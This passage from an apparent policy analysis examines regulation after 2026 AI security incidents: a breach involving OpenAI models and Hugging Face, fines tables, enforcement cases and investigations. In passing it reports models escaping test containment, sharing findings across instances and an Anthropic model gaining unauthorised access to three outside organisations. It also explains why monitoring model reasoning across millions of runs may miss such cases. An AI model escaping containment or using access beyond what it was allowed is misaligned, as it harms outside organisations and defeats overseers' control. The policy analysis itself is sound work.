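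*EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) adds that developers discovered most of the breaches long afterwards because they monitored their tests poorly. One advantage of EFF's approach is that security specialists already know how to isolate a test network and watch its outgoing traffic. A court or regulator can check such measures without first deciding whether a model "deceived" anyone.

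Supporters of new rules reply that existing practice was available to OpenAI and did not prevent the breach. Existing practice also assumes a human intruder working at human speed. According to Küsters, technical details presented in August showed many instances of the models sharing what they had found, so monitoring each instance separately could miss the pattern. Küsters also doubts that reading models' written reasoning gives much practical protection across millions of runs. Suppose a developer monitors ten million runs, of which ten go badly wrong, and its monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the rest. Analysts would have to find the ten real cases among about 10,000 false alarms.

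Members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, describes the first bill, which would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow or shut them down. The bill would also give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. In the same article, Laseter warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reports and leave the government less informed.

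EFF has the better argument on containment, where a legislature could require known precautions for dangerous tests. Its argument is weaker on reporting, because good engineering practice does not oblige a company to tell outsiders what went wrong. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report. Laseter's concern is a reason to protect companies that report early, for instance by keeping reports confidential, as California and New York already do. It is a weak reason to leave reporting voluntary, because the most open company then attracts the most criticism.

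### Maximum fines

European fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue, while the American frontier-model laws set fixed amounts. The last column of the table shows the maximum penalty for a company with annual revenue of €20 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million |
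| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (duties not yet in force) | The same | €600 million |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 2.5% or €15 million, whichever is higher | €500 million |
| GDPR, Articles 32 and 33 | 2% or €10 million, whichever is higher | €400 million |
| GDPR, breach of the basic security principle | 4% or €20 million, whichever is higher | €800 million |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
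| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan | About €1.2 million |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won | About €18,000 |

California's $1 million fine alone will not persuade a company with $20 billion in annual revenue to spend heavily on security, because the company takes in that much in about 26 minutes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Illinois's law also has civil penalties. None of the three laws lets an injured person sue under it, although people may still have claims under other laws.

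California and New York require smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but these developers face no fine for failing to report because the penalty clauses cover only large developers. According to IRMI, an American risk and insurance publisher, New York's clause names only "a large frontier developer".

Some of the maximum fines in European law cannot be imposed yet. The Commission can already fine model developers, including those that give incomplete answers to its questions. But the Cyber Resilience Act's article on fines applies only from 11 December 2027, 15 months after the Act's reporting duty takes effect. During those 15 months, a manufacturer that misses the 24-hour reporting deadline breaks the law but appears to risk no fine under the Act.

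### What authorities have found inadequate

The decided cases come from older data protection and consumer law. Two of them concern a bug in an open-source library that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023. For nine hours the bug also exposed payment details of about 1.2% of active subscribers.

South Korea's data protection commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about $2,800) in July 2023 for failing to report a leak within 24 hours. The leak affected 687 people in South Korea. The commission did not punish OpenAI for the bug that caused the leak, because it concluded that the company had not neglected the protection generally expected of it.

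Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for several violations, including failing to notify the authority of a data leak, training on personal data without a proper legal basis, and weak age checks. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. Because the fine covered several violations and was later annulled, its size is a poor guide to the penalty for a missed notification.

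In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Ring, Amazon's home camera business, of giving all employees and hundreds of contractors access to customers' videos, whether or not they needed it. The FTC also said that one employee had watched thousands of recordings of women, and that Ring had done too little to stop attackers from trying stolen or guessed passwords and had used videos to train algorithms without proper consent. Ring settled for $5.8 million in refunds and had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Having to delete models could cost an AI company far more than the refunds.

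Verkada sells security cameras with functions such as face recognition. In 2021 an intruder gained access to live video from about 150,000 of its cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of failing to require strong passwords, encrypt customer data adequately and secure its network. Verkada had to set up a security programme with outside assessments. It also paid a $2.95 million penalty, but for unwanted marketing emails. Both American cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC's standard was right.

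These authorities objected to late reports, excessive staff access, weak passwords and missing encryption, which would be failings in any online business. The cases give a provider no guidance on how many hidden instructions a model may follow or how thoroughly to screen training data.

### The investigations of 2026

The Hugging Face breach has led to investigations on both sides of the Atlantic. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes the American ones. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records and wrote that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, on 20 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and served a subpoena on 30 September. Bonta referred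 to "incidents" in the plural and is monitoring how the rest of the industry complies with Californian law.

Consumer law is an understandable choice because it lets a state act against unfair or misleading conduct without proving that a breach meets the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. But Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this affair, so the states may have to show that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions or that the breach exposed consumers' data.

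On 31 July, European Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). In October the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Anthropic received a request because one of its recent models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

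Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The companies could contest a fine on this ground, and a court would then have to interpret Article 2(8). Until a court rules, the AI Office can still learn a good deal from the companies' answers.

As of 5 December 2026, no authority has announced a ruling under Article 15 of the AI Act or under a frontier-model law. Article 15 does not yet bind anyone, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could bring the first case. It would probably be easier to prove that OpenAI broke a promise in its published framework about containing or monitoring models than that it failed to report an incident, because the state would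 need only the framework and the logs. To prove a failure to report, it would have to show deception and a higher catastrophic risk.
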